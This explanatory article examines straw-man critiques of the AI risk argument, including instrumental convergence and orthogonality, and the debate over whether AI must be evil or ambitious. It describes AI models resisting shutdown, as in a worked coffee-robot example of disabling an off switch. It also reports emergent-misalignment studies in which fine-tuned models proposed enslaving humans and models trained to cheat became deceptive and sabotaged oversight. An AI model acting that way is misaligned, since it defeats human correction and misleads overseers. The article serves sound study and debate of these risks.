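# Straw man versions of the AI risk argument

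## What is the AI risk argument, and what counts as a straw man of it?

The AI risk argument is that very capable artificial intelligence, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. As early as 1951, Alan Turing told BBC radio listeners that they should expect machines to take control at some stage. Computer scientists and philosophers have since developed the idea into an argument with separate premises. Proponents think the risk deserves serious concern, whatever probability they assign to it. Skeptics reject the argument or think the risk is greatly overstated.

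Much of the public debate is about other claims. Skeptics argue against the idea that machines will turn evil, that they will crave power as people do, or that nobody could turn them off, or they attribute the whole worry to films. Proponents answer that nobody serious believes such things and that the skeptics are attacking a straw man. Whether that answer is right depends on what proponents have written.

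### The premises

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early technical version of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, made the book-length case in 2014, and Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible*, restated it for general readers in 2019. Russell is a Berkeley professor and co-author of a textbook that over 1,300 universities use to teach AI. The bleakest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book has the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Between them the four texts support this outline:

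1. People may build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. Many different goals give a system reason to keep power and avoid correction.
4. People may fail to notice this, or to correct it, in time.

If all four hold, the result could be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm.

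Premise 1 is a claim about what is possible. Russell writes that his field is "planning to make entities that are far more powerful than humans", but he does not promise that it will succeed. In 2019 he thought success was quite unlikely within the next few years, but he still thought it prudent to prepare. He cites the precedent of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One such anecdote doesn't show how likely success is, and Russell also gives an example of the opposite mistake. The scientists who founded AI in 1956 hoped to make a significant advance on its central problems in a single summer.

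The problem in premise 2 is called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intended. Proponents give two accounts of how it arises. Russell attributes it to the way his field defines intelligence. In what he calls the standard model, engineers specify an objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. That works on a simulated chessboard, where the rules cover everything that matters. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify their real-world objectives completely and correctly, and that a machine built on the standard model gives no weight to whatever they left out. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Human Compatible*, he illustrated the gap with the example of sending someone for coffee. That person understands that you would like coffee on the whole,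 and that you do not want anyone killed to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies now make AI. In their book, quoted in a Lawfare review, they describe modern systems as "grown, not crafted". A large language model is made by a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves. Engineers do not write out the rules it follows, and nobody can simply read off what the finished system will pursue. A skeptic who shows that today's engineers do not give their models a fixed objective has therefore answered much of Russell's argument but little of Yudkowsky and Soares's.

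The orthogonality thesis is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out for itself what it ought to want. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. On that definition, a system could be superhumanly intelligent and have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

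Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also does not need to deny that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, since a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that takes. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not give a probability that a real system will end up with a bad goal, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that engineers could easily install any goal they chose. If the thesis is true, though, we cannot assume that an intelligent system will have good values because it is intelligent.

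Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Bostrom calls a value convergent when attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and he discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or for one whose rivals match it in power. He also says we can predict that agents will tend to pursue these values, but not the particular plan an agent will follow.

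Omohundro had reached much the same conclusion by another route. In a ten-minute conference presentation from 2008, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts from a theorem in economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own lights, and anyone who spots the flaw can take its money. According to the theorem, an agent is safe from this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as though it had a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, and always chose the action *a* with the highest expected score:

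EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

Omohundro argues that a system that can rewrite its own code would look for such flaws in itself and remove them. It would arrive at an explicit utility function and then protect it from change, because a future version with a different function would work against its present goals. Bostrom accepts most of Omohundro's conclusions but is less convinced by this argument for them. In the parallel case of bets against someone with incoherent beliefs, he notes that an agent who never expects to meet a savvy bookmaker loses little by leaving the incoherence alone. So a skeptic could refute the step from the theorem to real machines without refuting Bostrom's simpler reasoning about means and ends. Omohundro calls the tendencies "drives", a term Bostrom avoids because it suggests a psychological urge.

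Premise 4 is about people as much as machines. Russell expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to start early on acquiring resources and "defending against any possible attempt to interfere". Bostrom explains why people might not anticipate this. A system may cooperate because cooperation serves its goal for the time being. If its situation changes and it expects to do better by turning on people, its behavior will change at once, even though it would have behaved well in every test under the earlier conditions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds a commercial reason: developers may find aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

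The word "catastrophic" in the conclusion adds a value judgment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith also makes the value judgment a separate premise. A skeptic might accept every premise before it and still question whether people living comfortably under the machines' control had suffered a catastrophe.

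### Where proponents agree and where they part

In all four versions, the danger depends on how people build the machines, and none includes the claim that every possible advanced AI must be lethal. Omohundro's drives are tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, although he suspects one devoted to calculating pi would be technically easier to build. Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and treat human behavior as evidence about it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares limit their thesis to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

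They differ in how confident they are. If anyone builds superintelligence in that way, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, accepts the thesis after adding the word "probably". Bostrom's claim is weaker still. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction, gives his thesis as saying that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of explosive growth in machine intelligence. "Default" means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent the catastrophe.

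Carlsmith originally estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent by 2070. He assigned a rough probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. To use illustrative numbers rather than his own, six premises at 61 percent each give a product of about 5 percent. Someone can therefore think every step is more likely than not and still expect no catastrophe, though many proponents find even a 5 percent chance quite alarming. A rebuttal that shows only that doom is uncertain contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares but not Carlsmith.

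### Misuse and present harms

The AI risk argument is about misalignment, which is one of several worries about AI. Another is misuse, in which the machine does what its user wants, but the user wants something bad, such as a fraud or a weapon. Russell discusses misuse in a separate chapter from "overly intelligent AI", and the two problems call for different remedies. A perfectly obedient system would end the worry about misalignment but might make misuse worse. Someone who says that criminals and governments are the more pressing danger may well be right about priorities, but has not given a reason to reject any of the argument's four premises.

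Harms that AI already causes are harder to separate from the AI risk argument. Russell's leading example is the software that selects what people see on social media. It was designed to maximize clicks, and he argues that it learned to change users so that their clicks became easier to predict. If he is right, misalignment has already occurred in a system of no great intelligence. The AI risk argument concerns what the same misalignment would do in a system capable enough to resist correction. A present harm of this kind can be evidence for premise 2, but it does little to support premise 1 and does not by itself show that people have lost the ability to intervene.

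### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument, attacked in place of the real one. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, identify two ingredients: an attempt to refute a position and a misrepresentation of it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contains an example. The reviewer writes that the pair believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines", which will inevitably kill everyone. The claim about killing is close to the book's, but the book's thesis, like its title, begins with "if", so it does not claim that superintelligence will inevitably arrive.

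For a long time textbooks recognized only this kind. Talisse and Aikin, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), added a second, which doesn't require distorting anyone's argument. Brian Ribeiro, in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), describes the two forms as misrepresenting an opponent's argument and misrepresenting the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. The second is usually called the weak man, a real but comparatively weak argument attacked as if it were the other side's best.

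In his book, Russell describes how social media software manipulates its users, and he lists "the resurgence of fascism" and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences. Those are very large effects to attribute to a recommendation system, and in his shorter paper he says only that the manipulation may be contributing to polarization and extremism. A skeptic could quote the book accurately and show that fascism has other causes. But a skeptic who then claimed to have refuted the case for worrying about superhuman machines would be attacking a weak man, because Russell offers the passage as an "inkling" of the problem and his reasoning about objectives does not depend on it.

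*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Scott Aikin and John Casey, 2014) describes a hollow man as a silly position that a speaker invents, credits to a vaguely defined group and then refutes. The phrase "some say" often gives it away. A columnist who writes that some people expect their laptop to wake up one morning hating mankind has made a hollow man, unless an identifiable person has argued this. But absurdity alone does not prove that a position was invented. "Some people think a chess computer will fight anyone who tries to unplug it" sounds just as hollow, yet Omohundro told his 2008 audience that a chess robot would try to stop them from unplugging it unless its designers took great care.

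That case shows why readers cannot identify a straw man from the rebuttal alone. Aikin and Casey say in *Straw Man Arguments* that straw manning has no logical form of its own, because it is an argument about someone else's argument. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that readers must know what a correct representation would look like to detect it.

### When a simplification is fair

The four numbered premises above leave things out, as every summary does. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey hold that a straw man is fallacious because it uses a poor version of an argument to close the discussion early, or to paint the other side as too incompetent to deserve a hearing, and not because it is inaccurate. They imagine a music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. The teacher exaggerates to help the pupil hear her own intonation. Similarly,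 someone may fairly deal with the silliest argument against a proposal first, because many people believe it, and then go on to better ones.

By that standard, many rough paraphrases are not straw men. A writer for Mind Matters (2025) reduced Yudkowsky and Soares's book to three observations, but said that this meant "stepping over a lot of detail", so readers know there is more to look up. Presenting the same three observations as the book's whole argument and then dismissing them would be a straw man.

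Aikin and Casey also describe the opposite fault, the iron man, in which a defender replaces a poor argument with a better one and presents the better one as what the speaker meant. This can be unfair to critics, who then seem to have attacked something nobody said. Suppose a proponent says AI will certainly kill everyone, a skeptic objects to the certainty, and a third party protests that the proponent was only describing a risk. The third party has misrepresented the proponent, whom the skeptic quoted fairly.

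### A three-part test

Three questions will sort most cases, whichever side is speaking:

1. Who, according to the critic, holds the claim?
2. Did they hold it?
3. Does the rebuttal still work when the real claim is put back?

The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2015), shows why the first two belong together. Criticizing a named person for a foolish view is not a straw man if the person holds that view. When some members of a group hold the view, criticizing the group for it is unfair only if the critic overstates how common it is, and settling that requires measurement. Caplan thinks the most common real offence is to assume that a position's best defenders reason no better than its ordinary supporters.

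One of his readers objected that he is too lenient with critics, because a writer who sets out to debunk a whole philosophy but answers only its worst arguments has not debunked it, even if most adherents believe those arguments. The objection is sound, and question 1 can accommodate it. A critic who says that many people who fear AI hold a particular mistaken belief needs evidence about many people, while one who says the AI risk argument is wrong has to answer the people who make it best.

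Question 3 keeps the test from penalizing misstatements that don't affect the objection. Skeptic Ink's *The Use and Misuse of Straw Men in Argumentation* (2014) describes a biologist who cites geological evidence against creationists who think the Earth is 4,000 years old. A creationist who thinks it is 6,000 years old cannot call this a fallacy, because the same evidence refutes both figures. The Reason review does better on this question than on question 2. Its writer also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. That objection concerns the step from superintelligence to extinction, so it still applies when the missing "if" is restored. An objection that superintelligence may never arrive would do worse, since Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it without giving up their thesis.

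A critic can also do well on the first two questions and still be mistaken. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) names Omohundro and disputes a claim close to the one he made. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its makers defined, so more computing power could never lead the program to pursue that goal by acting outside the game. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to achieve its goal, and his chess robot can act outside the game. The piece anticipates this reply and considers algorithms with a wider search space.

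## Do people who fear AI think it will turn evil?

People who make the AI risk argument usually say that malice was never their worry, and this is largely true of their writings. Some skeptics object that a machine has no reason to hate anyone. They argue that hatred needs emotions, which nobody has given a computer, so people who expect AI to turn on us must be mistaking it for a person. However, experiments since 2025 have produced language models that do talk like villains, which neither side had expected.

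### The rebuttal

In February 2016 the AI scientist Yann LeCun wrote on Facebook that a machine could take over the world only if it were an artificial general intelligence, with abilities as broad as a person's, and "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". He suggested that if anyone built one, engineers could build a narrower AI solely to destroy it. LeCun put the whole post between mock tags that marked it as not really serious. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, took only the plan for a defensive AI as a joke, since LeCun had expressed his skepticism about the risk before.

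Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, argued in the magazine that believing a superintelligence would be evil "in any emotional sense" means assuming it has traits such as vengeance and bellicosity. He wrote that no programmer would bother to include them. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) quotes him at length.

Commentators still ask why an AI would want to harm people. *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, a 2026 commentary in Fair Observer, accepts that an AI connected to computers could do enormous damage through energy supplies or hospitals. It then asks, partly as a joke, why an AI would want to, when people have shown it only "kindness, consideration and even love". It also finds a possible answer in Darwin, since natural selection produces behavior that looks purposeful in organisms with no conscious desire to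 survive. That answer is much closer to what proponents of the AI risk argument say than the original question is.

Shermer's best objection comes from the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all". It is stronger than the one about vengeance because it applies to harmless goals as well as hateful ones. If Chorost is right, such a machine would have no goals to protect, so premise 3 of the AI risk argument, that many goals give a system reason to keep power, would fail.

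### What proponents wrote

Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to LeCun that he did not know of anyone who was concerned about malevolent AI. He wrote that the concern in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and elsewhere is about convergent instrumental goals that are "incidentally harmful to human society". *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also lists the fear of machines turning evil as a myth and responds that "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." That slogan is misleading on its own, since a competent machine with good goals would be very welcome, but the next sentence adds that people need to make sure the machine's goals are aligned with theirs.

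Both sources compare people to ants on a building site. The institute imagines people who want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, and Torres imagines bulldozers clearing land for a suburb. The builders do not hate ants, but the ants die anyway, because the builders are more powerful and want something else. The comparison shows that one party can destroy another without hating it, but it does not show that AI will ever have that kind of power over people. A skeptic can accept the point about hatred and still deny that people will end up in the ants' position, because people, unlike the ants, design the more powerful party, can test it before using it, and can keep the means to shut it down.

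To answer the point about feelings, both sources use the example of a heat-seeking missile. The institute says the simplest explanation of the missile's behavior is that it has a goal of hitting its target, and that someone being chased by one would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. Torres adds a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward, which is a poor example because the bulldozer pursues nothing and anyone who reaches the cab can stop it. The missile is a better example, although it can't plan. A chess program can plan, and it chooses moves that lead to checkmate without, as far as anyone knows, enjoying the win. Chorost's claim is therefore plausible only if "want" means a felt desire, and the AI risk argument doesn't require machines to want things in that sense.

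Shermer does badly on the three questions from the previous section. He attributes the mistake to "most AI doomsday prophecies", which identifies nobody, and Torres replies that warnings against projecting human psychology onto AI are among the most common points in the safety literature. Shermer's rebuttal also fails against the real claim, since a machine with no desire for vengeance could still have the wrong goal. But Torres overreaches in saying that "no serious AI expert" worries about an evil takeover. Any counterexample can be dismissed as not "serious", and some advocates have talked of demons.

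LeCun, by contrast, claimed that a takeover would require malevolence, not that proponents expect it. That is a substantive disagreement with the argument, although he gave no reason for it in the post. Earlier in the post he had made a stronger objection, that disaster would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety, as if someone had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. This objection has nothing to do with malice and directly addresses premises 2 and 4. Muehlhauser did not answer it directly, but he quoted a passage from Stuart Russell suggesting that one ordinary mistake might be enough.

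### How indifference could do harm

Russell argues that a system with an incomplete objective, one that depends on only some of the variables the system can set, will often set the others to extreme values.

Torres gives a homely case, a self-driving car with the single goal of reaching the airport as quickly as possible. The passenger might arrive covered in vomit, and in legal trouble if the car ran anyone over on the way. Some simple mathematics shows why. Let the distance be *d* and the speed *v*, so that the trip takes *d*/*v*. Suppose that danger and discomfort grow with the square of the speed, and that *c* is the weight the passenger would give them. A sensible instruction would be to minimize

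*J*(*v*) = *d*/*v* + *c* × *v*²

which gives a best speed of (*d*/2*c*)^(1/3). Now suppose that nobody thought to mention safety, so that *c* is zero. *J* then keeps falling as *v* rises, and the car goes as fast as its engine allows. The car bears the passenger no ill will. Safety simply isn't in the sum, and the car sacrifices it because doing so saves time. If speed had no effect on safety, leaving safety out would have done no harm, so Russell's extreme values depend on a trade-off between what the designer specified and what the designer forgot.

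The more capable the car is, the more harm the omission can cause, even if the car feels nothing toward anyone. A car with a weak engine can do only limited damage. One that plans better might take a shortcut through a farm field, an example Torres also uses. One that could control the city's traffic lights might hold every other driver at red. If it could also predict that the passenger was about to shout "stop", it would have a reason to prevent the shout, because stopping takes time.

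Torres then goes further than the example allows, claiming that a superintelligence whose goals were "even slightly misaligned" could cause human extinction. On this view, getting values 90 percent right is like dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly. But if the programmer in the example includes safety and gives it half its proper weight, the car drives about 26 percent faster than the passenger would like. That error may be dangerous, but it is limited, unlike the result of leaving safety out. The analogy holds only if human values as a whole behave like a phone number rather than like the weight *c*, and nobody has established whether they do.

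The car's written objective also makes it a poor guide to today's language models. A chatbot asked for a quick route to the airport will not normally suggest driving over pedestrians, because it has learned what people mean by such requests. Skeptics of the old thought experiments have been right on this point. But the chatbot learned this from a vast amount of human writing, which also contains many villains.

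### Models that talk like villains

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that *Nature* published the following January. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary, gives the main figures. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 synthetic coding tasks meant to make the model write code with security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The team found the same effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and called it emergent misalignment.

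*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), then showed that fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment without insecure code. The team generated bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. They graded its answers to 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count by itself. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and the corresponding sets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

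Safety training made little difference to these results, since a version of GPT-4o without it became misaligned in much the same way. The effect also appeared when the team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers without giving it any examples to copy. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team produced a stronger effect, getting misaligned answers 40 percent of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, while 99 percent of its answers remained coherent.

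The researchers in these experiments never directly trained the model to recommend bank robbery or the enslavement of humanity. The results are therefore good evidence for premise 2, that AI systems may pursue something nobody intended, or at least for the weaker claim that training can change a model's conduct in ways its makers did not foresee. They are not evidence that a model hates anyone, since most of these tests measured only what the model wrote. Malice is still not a premise of the AI risk argument, which would be just as strong if no model had ever written anything hostile.

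The Future of Life Institute, a proponent of the AI risk argument, now seems to have been too quick to call the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring". A highly capable system that acted like a villain could be very dangerous whether or not it felt any hostility, for the same reason that the missile is dangerous. Skeptics who rely on AI's lack of emotion face the same problem, because a model evidently needs no emotion to give the answers a malicious person would give.

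Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on real coding problems, a fault that could easily arise by accident when a company rewards a model for passing tests. Those models scored zero on the main test for malicious answers, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This finding is less dramatic than some of the others but may matter more. Premise 4 is that people may fail to notice a problem in time, and a model that quietly misleads its supervisors illustrates this better than one that announces plans for world domination.

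Other findings in the same work favor the skeptics. Thirty-five steps of further training on secure code removed almost all of the misalignment, leaving a rate of 0.1 percent, and the same amount of training on good health advice left 0.5 percent. A fault that engineers can see and fix with so little training does not look much like lost control. Wang and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result, because they already knew what bad behavior to look for and an automatic grader could spot it easily.

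### Learned personas and their critics

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers an explanation for why a model trained to give bad car advice might also recommend robbing a bank. Models learn patterns of behavior from text, so they can start to act like different "personas", or types of people. A model can get better at giving bad advice by shifting toward a character who would give it, and it then takes on the rest of that character's behavior too.

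Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. They narrowed 2.1 million components to the roughly 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and then to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Some of the retrained o3-mini models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

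In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later extended the account to four models that anyone can download. They induced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by amplifying single components. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with those components, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any narrow training, which addresses the worry that the persona is only a label researchers attach to a model after it has gone wrong.

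*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, generalizes from results like these. It proposes that a person talking to an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. It also recommends anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology, which Torres had told Shermer safety researchers never do. Anthropic describes emergently misaligned models as "generally evil" in its account of research on persona vectors. A skeptic who objects to talk of evil AI in 2026 is therefore no longer attacking a hollow man, as long as the objection is to this research and not to the AI risk argument as a whole.

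Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona hides an ordinary fact about machine learning, that models generalize to questions resembling their training data. They fine-tuned six models on harmful data and tested them on 822 prompts. Before the training, they had measured how far each prompt lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the examples later drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where -1 would mean that distance ranked the answers perfectly. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as medical advice written as code, cut the misalignment by about half on average without changing the content.

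They also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models simply told to act evil. They reasoned that the two groups should behave alike if fine-tuning merely switched on an evil character. Distance predicted the fine-tuned models' answers, with an average correlation of -0.75, but the average for the instructed models was only -0.08.

That second average combines very different results. The correlation was -0.66 for one instructed model, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for another, so the two largely cancel out. The persona account also doesn't require a model to play the villain equally in every conversation. A character that emerges mostly in familiar settings would also make the effect depend on distance. Li and colleagues have good evidence that the effect is uneven and partly predictable, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff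 and colleagues, 2026) also found it broad but uneven. Li and colleagues have weaker evidence that no persona is involved, and they conclude only that a general evil persona "does not capture the full picture".

Another criticism is that misalignment rates depend on how answers are graded. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical model answers under different grading rules and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless material. After training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.9 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5 percent after training on toilet humor. Some of what looks like learned evil may therefore be a general disturbance that any strange training causes. That probably doesn't account for all of it, because some of the other rates are much higher, but researchers can't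 simply subtract one rate from another when the models and graders differ.

Gupta and colleagues would let researchers use words like "deception", but ask them to define such words by what they can observe and to make claims about a model's intent only after experiments have ruled out other causes. They would still accept bad behavior as enough reason to monitor a model, even when nobody has shown what causes it.

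## Does the argument need AI to have human-like ambition?

The AI risk argument assumes that machines will plan toward goals and that staying switched on is useful for most goals. It does not require them to be ambitious. Skeptics who say that AI lacks the human appetite for power may well be right, but that objection does not address either assumption. Several of these skeptics have also answered the argument that proponents make, and those answers deserve more attention than the famous phrases about alpha males and toasters.

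### Ambition and evolution

In the best-known phrasing of this objection, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he argues that they confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to attain a goal, but it does not supply the goal. He argues that human reasoning comes with a taste for dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through natural selection, a competitive process that machines designed by engineers have not gone through.

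The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive without giving it a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Because AI never had to evolve a survival instinct, they write, "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it".

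Much of this is right. People sometimes argue that a smarter machine will wipe us out as we wiped out the dodo, which assumes a rivalry they need to prove. But both sides already accept that intelligence and goals are distinct. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Pinker called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for a point that David Hume had already made. If the two are distinct, intelligence no more brings kind goals with it than cruel ones. Zador and LeCun's essay stops at "whatever goals we set", but the AI risk argument is about what could follow from those goals.

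The evolutionary reasoning also has a gap. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, quotes Zador and LeCun's claim and questions the assumption behind it. Developers keep the models that perform well and discard the rest, which is a form of selection, though closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Language models also learn from human writing, including writing about ambitious characters. A machine could acquire human-like habits without having evolved, though neither fact shows that any AI has a drive for power.

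The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further than Pinker or LeCun in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He writes that AI "doesn't want" and "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than your toaster will. a16z, the firm he co-founded, released a podcast on the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and re-released it in January 2026.

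Pinker, Zador and LeCun accept that machines can have goals and deny only that those goals must include domination. Andreessen also denies that machines can have goals, which is harder to defend because a chess program plans how to reach checkmate without being alive. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, also noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and later describes AI as math and code.

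Andreessen's more serious complaint is that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. Many of their scenarios are untestable, but a prediction does follow from the reasoning about off switches. A capable planner whose objective includes nothing about shutdown will interfere with its off switch when doing so takes little effort. The next section describes tests of roughly this kind.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a subtler version of the same doubt. He argues that nearly all takeover scenarios tacitly assume AI systems will be autonomous agents with unitary goals, as people are. He thinks a language model that deceives someone shows only the appearance of deception, just as one that professes undying love shows only the appearance of romance. In his view, there is no cohesive agent whose survival is at stake.

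Boudry grants that the appearance can be worrying enough. His point about unitary goals matters more than his point about survival, because the argument depends on a machine that keeps working toward the same result long enough to plan around obstacles, whether or not it has interests of its own.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell replies to Pinker and LeCun by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article taken from his book. He argues that a machine will have a desire for self-preservation even if engineers don't build one in, as a subgoal of whatever objective they do build in. His usual example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

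A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that it values nothing else. There is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch it off before it gets back. It can disable the switch before it sets out, at a cost of 0.01 in time and effort. Its two options have these expected values:

- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

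A robot that picks the higher number disables the switch. The sum contains no fear of death and no wish to be in charge. If the designers add a penalty *h* for disabling the switch, that option is worth 0.99 − *h*, and any *h* above 0.09 reverses the choice. More generally, if the task is worth *V*, the chance of being switched off is *p* and disabling costs *c*, the robot disables the switch whenever

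*p* × *V* > *c* + *h*

Small changes to the numbers produce different behavior:

| Case | Leave the switch | Disable it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| Penalty of 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Disable |
| Penalty of 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leave |
| Chance of switch-off only 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | Leave |
| Task worth 1,000, penalty of 0.20 | 900 | 999.79 | Disable |

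Russell claimed that the robot will act on any chance of being switched off, "however small". That is true only if acting carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the robot ignores any risk below 1 percent. The bottom row is less reassuring, because a penalty that easily deters the robot when the task is fetching one cup of coffee doesn't deter it when the task is worth a thousand times as much.

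The calculation shows that ambition is unnecessary, but it assumes that the robot knows the switch exists, understands what it does, can reach it and chooses its actions by comparing their results. Many AI systems meet none of these conditions.

### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun shared the *Scientific American* essay on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds objected that it missed the point. He wrote that the people most worried about AI think power and survival help with almost any goal, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly. The thread that followed, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is probably the best public argument on the subject. Russell gave the coffee robot example and called it "a simple mathematical observation". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun for his response.

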